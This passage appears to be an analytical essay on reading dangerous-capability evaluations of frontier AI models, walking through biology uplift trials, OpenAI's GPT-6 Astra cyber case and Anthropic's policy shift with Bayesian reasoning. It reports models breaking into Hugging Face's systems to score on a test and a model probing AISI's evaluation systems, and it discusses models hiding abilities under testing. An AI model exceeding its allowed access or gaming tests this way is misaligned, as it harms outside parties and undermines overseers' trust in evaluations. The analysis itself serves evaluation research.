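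Novices get some of this benefit when they work at a computer, but laboratory results are much less clear. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such trials, is the source for the number of participants in the computer study.

| Study | Novices | Result without AI | Result with AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
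| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 | About 5% of answers correct | Over 17% correct | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, three core laboratory tasks | 153 | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, estimate for a typical laboratory task | 153 | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The 4.16 is an odds ratio, so the share of correct answers rose somewhat less, to between three and four times its original level.

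Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the best AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Earlier laboratory trials had included ten people at most. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together model the production of a virus. Five people in the internet group completed the three core tasks, compared with four in the AI group.

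With so few successes, this is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The interval for the core tasks runs from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Other results favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. They combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, which gave the estimate of 1.42, with an 86% probability that AI helped at least a little.

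The trial is more informative about large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing such studies to detect the smallest increase that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. Both laboratory intervals end at 2.62, so a fivefold benefit for novices under these conditions is very unlikely. Inferring such a benefit from the mid-2025 virology scores would have been a false positive, even though the virology test accurately measured what it was testing.

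Two things limit how far this applies to newer models. The notebooks showed that the participants' difficulties came partly from bad advice, which newer models may not give. And some laboratory work no longer requires manual skill. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three tasks that call for both biology and programming, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. One task was to write instructions for a laboratory robot. When the researchers ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences, so for that task, at least, success on the computer carried over to the laboratory.

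Laboratory trials take months, so developers still rely on quicker substitutes. The company Reflection tested whether its Beam model helped novices more than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Graders checked each plan against 14 elements that a successful one would need. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the study was small, that its result was not statistically significant, and that nobody tested whether the plans would work. It treats the result as one input among several, which is about as much as a trial of this type can support. Even a clear difference between the two models would have shown only that one helps people write better plans.

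### When a misfire reveals a danger

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models got answers by breaking into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face (Epoch AI, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

A score obtained this way is worthless as a measure of the benchmark's own tasks, but it is stronger evidence of hacking ability than an honest pass would have been, because the target was a real company's system rather than an exercise. The misfire formula assumes that k is the same whether or not the danger is present. That is reasonable when a model finds an answer in a file someone left behind, but wrong when the shortcut requires the skill the evaluator is testing for.

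Suppose a hacking test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% when it works as intended, but there is a 5% chance that the model takes a shortcut. If any model that takes the shortcut passes, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 15. If the shortcut itself requires advanced hacking, and a model without that ability succeeds at it only 2% of the time, the ratio is about 86. An evaluator who reads the transcript can improve on both estimates, because she will know whether the pass came from a shortcut and how difficult the shortcut was. If the model copied a walkthrough from the internet, the ratio is about 1. If it took the shortcut that requires advanced hacking, the ratio is 50, even though the test misfired.

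The incident was more informative about how the models would behave than about their abilities. They had attacked an outside company merely to score well on a test, and capability evaluations do not normally measure whether a model would do that. Epoch AI's view of the models' abilities changed little, since earlier benchmarks and expert assessments had already led it to expect this level of ability. AISI had a similar experience with a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying until its attempts to get into AISI's evaluation systems set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

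Automatically counting cheating as failure is sensible for most software tasks, but it can give the wrong answer in a test of hacking. If a model cheats by breaking in, the rule records a successful break-in as evidence that the model can't hack. Evaluators would do better to mark the original task as unmeasured and report the break-in separately, as a positive result for a different and possibly more serious danger.

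## How AI developers have acted on positive capability tests

In August 2026 OpenAI had to act on a capability test result for a new model, GPT-6 Astra, before it knew whether the result was correct. It tightened its controls on the model and concluded 25 days later that the model had reached the capability threshold.

### The Astra case

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, at all levels of severity, without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its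 earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

These steps used substantial computing power and delayed work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Many Astra workloads were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewarded attempts. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and it gave both that incident and the Astra result as reasons for slowing down.

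OpenAI also allows for false alarms from the new monitoring system. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold and described some of the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known bugs into working attacks. The benchmark uses 41 old vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and OpenAI worried that Astra had learned about them in training. In one example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received the description and patch of a bug from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different bug, from 2024, and used that one to break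 in.

OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces the scores:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 older vulnerabilities | 100% | 78.5% |
| Fresh set, 20 recent vulnerabilities | 39.0% | 11.5% |

The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't measure how much contamination had inflated Astra's score. Sol's score fell by an even larger proportion. The scoring may also differ, because ExploitBench combines a model's results over five attempts and gives credit for partial progress, while OpenAI describes the fresh result as a rate of arbitrary code execution, the last and hardest stage. The fresh set is more useful for comparing the two models. Astra's lead over Sol grew when Astra could not have memorised the bugs. Astra also found and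 used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test, which is hard to explain by memory.

Both tests were still narrower than the threshold, since they covered a single piece of software and started from a known bug. OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system, and told it to find its own way in. They supervised for safety and checked the results but gave no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that took control of the computer through the browser. The experts then discovered that the build they had given it lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into a hardened configuration of the operating system within 12 hours.

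When OpenAI asked exactly what the model had beaten, it found that the first browser result was a false positive for the claim that mattered. If the company had stopped at 29 hours, it would have reached the right conclusion from a faulty test.

An outside test by the security company Irregular was less decisive. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for Sol. But it solved none in the hardest class, and none of its attacks succeeded against a fully hardened target. In one case it took over a process in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a further exploit.

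OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The company judged that its safeguards made the risk of severe harm low enough. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August, before announcing any conclusion about the threshold, because the new security requirements were in place. Both the pause and the restart depended more on the state of the safeguards than on whether the threshold had been reached.

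### A Bayesian reconstruction

OpenAI published no probabilities, so those in this reconstruction are illustrative. The prior probability that Astra meets the Critical threshold is 20%. A model at that level would get a perfect ExploitBench score with probability 0.95. A model below it would do so with probability 0.3, which is high because the bugs were old and Sol, a model below the threshold, had already scored 78.5%.

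The perfect score multiplies the odds of 1 to 4 by 0.95 / 0.3, or about 3.2, which raises the probability from 20% to 44%. This is far from proof, but it justifies considerable precaution. By the rule for action thresholds, tightening controls was worthwhile at 44% as long as the harm from an unnecessary slowdown would be less than about 79% of the benefit from a necessary one.

The table adds the later evidence. The last column shows what happens if the fresh test shares a fault with the first.

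| Evidence | Probability if Critical | Probability if not | Posterior, independent tests | Posterior, shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | – | 20% | 20% |
| Perfect score on ExploitBench | 0.95 | 0.3 | 44% | 44% |
| Strong result on fresh vulnerabilities | 0.9 | 0.1 | 88% | 51% |
| Success in expert assessments | 0.8 | 0.05 | 99% | 94% |
| No success on Irregular's hardened targets | 0.4 | 0.9 | 98% | 88% |

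If the tests are independent, a strong result on the fresh set raises the probability from 44% to 88%, and a weak one would have lowered it to 8%. Few other checks could have changed the probability as much in either direction, so building the new test was worth the effort.

The last column assumes a 20% chance of a fault, such as a defect in the grading program, that makes a model pass both tests regardless of ability. This fault accounts for two-thirds of the 0.3 in the table. A model below the threshold that passed the first test would now pass the second 70% of the time instead of 10%. The second pass would therefore multiply the odds by only 1.3, raising the probability from 44% to 51%.

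OpenAI's fresh set removed contamination, but it kept ExploitBench's basic design and tested the same software. A limitation in that design can produce a misleading positive result, just as a broken grader can. For example, a model that could exploit known bugs but not find new ones might do well on both sets and still fall short of Critical.

The expert assessments are valuable because they don't use that design. In the last column, they raise the probability from 51% to 94%, a much larger increase than when the earlier tests were sound. Irregular's finding lowers the probability, but only slightly, because a stronger set-up might have succeeded. OpenAI's experts, for instance, let Astra use up to 64 helper agents.

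The remaining uncertainty is partly about the wording of the threshold, which requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI has described expert assessments of one browser and one operating system, so someone who fully accepts both results could still argue that two systems do not count as "many".

### The "cannot rule out" rule

OpenAI's August decision followed a rule that developers had already used in biology. Under this rule, a developer applies the safeguards for a threshold unless it can show that the model is below that threshold, so it applies them when a test is inconclusive.

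To rule out an ability, a developer must get the posterior probability that the model has it below some low limit. If the limit is 5%, a model with a prior of 20% is above it before testing, so the developer needs a negative result that is at least 4.75 times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. An easy benchmark soon stops producing negative results, because every new model passes it, whether or not the model is dangerous.

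In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" safeguards, which mainly protect against the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could no longer show that the model didn't need these safeguards, though it had not established that the model did. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

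More than a year later, neither company had settled the question. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model, released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them puts the model in the category CB-1, which covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and it has "conservatively" treated its recent models as passing it.

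OpenAI likewise treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, according to the model's system card. It ran four tests of laboratory knowledge that a novice would lack and compared the scores with thresholds based mostly on expert performance.

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
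| Faults in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Faults in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. This makes a missed danger less likely and a false positive more likely. On the tacit-knowledge test, this rule raised Astra's score from below the threshold to above it, but it probably didn't create a false positive. The two scores imply that Astra refused about 27% of the questions and answered about 86% of the rest correctly. If it had answered the refused questions with the same accuracy, it would still have scored above the threshold.

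The larger doubt is whether a high score on any of these tests means a novice could make a weapon. OpenAI says further laboratory trials may change its classification.

The company resolved its doubts about Astra's cyber abilities within weeks because it could let the model attack a real browser in a closed environment. No equivalent test exists for a biological weapon. By the time a laboratory trial ends, developers have released stronger models, so the result no longer settles the decision they face.

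### Anthropic's move towards overall risk

Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because of this difficulty. Under the original version, written in September 2023, crossing a capability threshold would trigger the company's own safeguards. Anthropic also hoped to use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act.

When it announced the third version in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that this had mostly not happened. Its models had approached thresholds without clearly passing them, and it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". The models now passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to support a strong argument that it was high. Anthropic had added the safeguards anyway, at what it considered a reasonable cost, but concluded that its own uncertainty made a "weak external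 case" for others to do the same.

Anthropic cited uncertain tests as one reason for the change, along with a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the policy's higher requirements alone. One of those requirements was protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible".

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy still lists capability thresholds that would call for stronger measures, but as recommendations for the industry. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report that considers a model's abilities and safeguards together and rates the remaining danger.

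The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February and gave these ratings:

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models inside powerful organisations | Very low but not negligible |
| AI that greatly speeds up research in key fields | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

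In terms of Bayes' rule, the old policy required a fixed response once the posterior probability of an ability was high enough. The new one depends on how much expected harm remains after the response, which is closer to what a decision-maker needs to know. A 90% chance that a model could help a terrorist may be tolerable if safeguards nearly always stop him, while even a 10% chance may be intolerable without them.

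A developer can also change a graded risk rating when no threshold has been crossed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests left it less certain how models would behave.

The drawback is that "low" isn't defined by a number. One reader may take it to mean one chance in a hundred and another one in a million, and nobody outside the company can check whether a rating was right. A threshold is crude, but it commits the developer to a response before the result is known. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the old version had made it easy to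 think otherwise.

The new approach also makes it less urgent for Anthropic to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says that determining this exactly is "less consequential" once the necessary safeguards are in place, so the company may discuss it in less detail. This is correct for Anthropic's own decision about those safeguards, since no answer would change it. But a government deciding whether to regulate other developers would still want to know whether the model had crossed the threshold.

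### Whether precaution dulls the signal

The usual argument for a low action threshold also supports acting on an unconfirmed positive, since missing safeguards could do far more harm than unnecessary ones. In the Astra case, if OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have spent most of August training and testing a Critical model under controls designed for a weaker one.

One objection is that precaution does more harm than it appears to, because much of the harm falls on outsiders. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's filters will continue to block some harmless requests about cybersecurity out of caution. OpenAI warns that its safeguards for Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems. If a defender can't use the model to find a flaw before an attacker does, the precaution has caused harm. That harm is part of the damage done by a false alarm, so a developer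 that counts only the harm to itself will set its threshold for taking precautions too low. Both companies try to limit the harm by giving vetted users wider access.

A separate objection is that the public learns less from a precaution when developers take precautions more readily. Suppose a developer says "we cannot rule it out" about 99% of models that have an ability and 50% of models that don't. The statement doubles the odds that a model has the ability, so a reader who began at 20% should move to 33%. If caution or weak tests lead the developer to say the same about 90% of models without the ability, the reader should move only to 22%. Anthropic described this problem from a developer's perspective when it complained that its external case was weak.

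A developer can avoid this loss by taking the precaution and reporting its evidence separately. OpenAI partly did this with Astra. It announced its doubt in August, named the more serious finding as a separate conclusion in September, and published scores that readers could weigh. Adding a probability would have helped, because "We can't rule it out" could mean anything from a 6% chance to near certainty, and those call for different responses from a government or a hospital's security staff.

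The precautionary labels in biology are a harder case because developers have neither confirmed nor withdrawn them in more than a year. A developer could attach a review date to such a label and state what evidence would justify removing it. Otherwise, the label gradually comes to reflect only the developer's caution, not anything about a particular model.

### Strong scores below a threshold

Critics of the 2025 reports made the opposite complaint, that developers publish alarming scores and then declare a model safe without explaining why. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat experts on several biology tests, but the company placed it just below the High threshold without saying what score would have put it above. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need the safeguards it had given Opus 4, and repeatedly noted that Sonnet was the weaker model. That is true, but it doesn't show that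 Sonnet was safe.

Critics also suspected that developers' testing methods lowered their models' scores, for instance by allowing one attempt where a real user could make several. If so, even the high scores understated what the models could do.

Developers reply that a full explanation could be dangerous. OpenAI has written detailed biological attack scenarios to test its safeguards, and it shows the scenarios only to selected outside experts because publishing them might help an attacker. Developers also reply that a precise explanation may not exist. Anthropic says that the science of evaluation cannot yet give decisive answers.

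A developer should still say which results its judgement depends on, and the reports of 2026 do this better. OpenAI now gives a threshold for each of its biology tests and says where it came from, so readers can dispute it. To set thresholds for three new tests of the more serious Critical level, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts, and it concedes that setting them was difficult. Astra passed none of the three tests.

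Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short because the model seldom has original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch.

The evidence comes largely from small panels of experts who worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median was 2. Two of three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4. When three people disagree this much, the rating depends heavily on whom the company asked.

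One exercise suggested that the threshold had been reached. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, gave five teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI models. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

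This result looks a lot like a model substituting for scarce knowledge, but it is modest evidence about CB-2. There were only five teams, no team worked without the model for comparison, and a plant pathologist with a doctorate is not one of a handful of world-leading specialists. If such teams would do this well with 90% of models above the threshold and 50% of those below it, the result multiplies the odds that this model is above the threshold by 1.8.

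Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross CB-2, but thought the method would soon be inadequate because it needs scarce experts and a lot of time, and both will be in shorter supply as models get stronger. They also objected that no independent body had checked the unpublished evidence behind the CB-2 decision. OpenAI's biology results for Astra included tests by an outside nonprofit, SecureBio. Because Anthropic was uncertain about its own judgement, it kept the restrictions on advanced biology that it had imposed on the previous model, Mythos 5. These reduce the harm if Anthropic is wrong, but don't give outsiders any more reason to trust its judgement.

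Anthropic handled a different result less convincingly. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy and the targets were simulated people. These are sound reasons to doubt that the model could manipulate real people, but they don't show that it couldn't. In biology, the company treats an inconclusive result as a reason to act as if the model had the ability. Manipulation might deserve a different rule if it does less harm, but the weakness of the test doesn't justify one.

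### Whether results can settle disagreements

Developers often hope that testing will bring people who disagree about AI risk closer to agreement. Bayes' rule partly supports this hope. The table covers three people with different priors for the claim that Astra is Critical, and is based on the earlier illustrative figures for independent tests.

| Prior | After ExploitBench | After the fresh test | After the expert assessments |
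|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 37% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% | 88% | 99% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% | 99.9% |

The first result widens the gap between them from 58 to 77 percentage points. They roughly agree only after the expert assessments. So a public dispute that grows after the first alarming test doesn't mean that anyone is being unreasonable or that further tests are useless.

The calculation assumes that all three agree on how often a harmless model would get the same results. People usually don't agree on this, and the same results can then move them further apart. Suppose two people both start at 20%. One accepts the figures above and reaches 88% after the fresh test. The other thinks that a model below the threshold would pass each of the first two tests 80% of the time, and reaches only 25%.

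A sceptic can always find an assumption that explains away a high score. A model that had memorised a test's answers and could do nothing else would get a perfect score, so the score alone can't refute the belief that models work this way. A pessimist can likewise suppose that a model recognises tests and hides its abilities, and then no low score will reassure him. Both interpret the results using a theory about how models generalise, and the tests don't directly measure whether that theory is true.

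This argument holds for a single benchmark but is weaker against testing in general, because evaluators can design a test to check the objection. If Astra had memorised its answers, as a sceptic might say, it should fail on bugs that became public after its training. If it could exploit only bugs that others had found, it should find none of its own. Astra's results contradicted both predictions. The sceptic can still offer other explanations, but each is less plausible than the last.

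Scores from weaker models also help. People who disagree about Astra may still agree that Sol is below the Critical threshold, so they can use Sol's results as a shared estimate of what a model below the threshold can do. Sol's 78.5% on ExploitBench supports the sceptic's view that a high score there means little, while its 11.5% on the fresh set counts against the idea that any good model would do well on that set. Publishing results for several models would be better, because one is a small sample.

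Such comparisons work best when both sides say beforehand what they expect. If a sceptic has agreed that a working attack on a current browser would change his mind, he can't easily blame the test afterwards. Nor can a developer easily call a score inconclusive after naming it as the point at which it would add safeguards.
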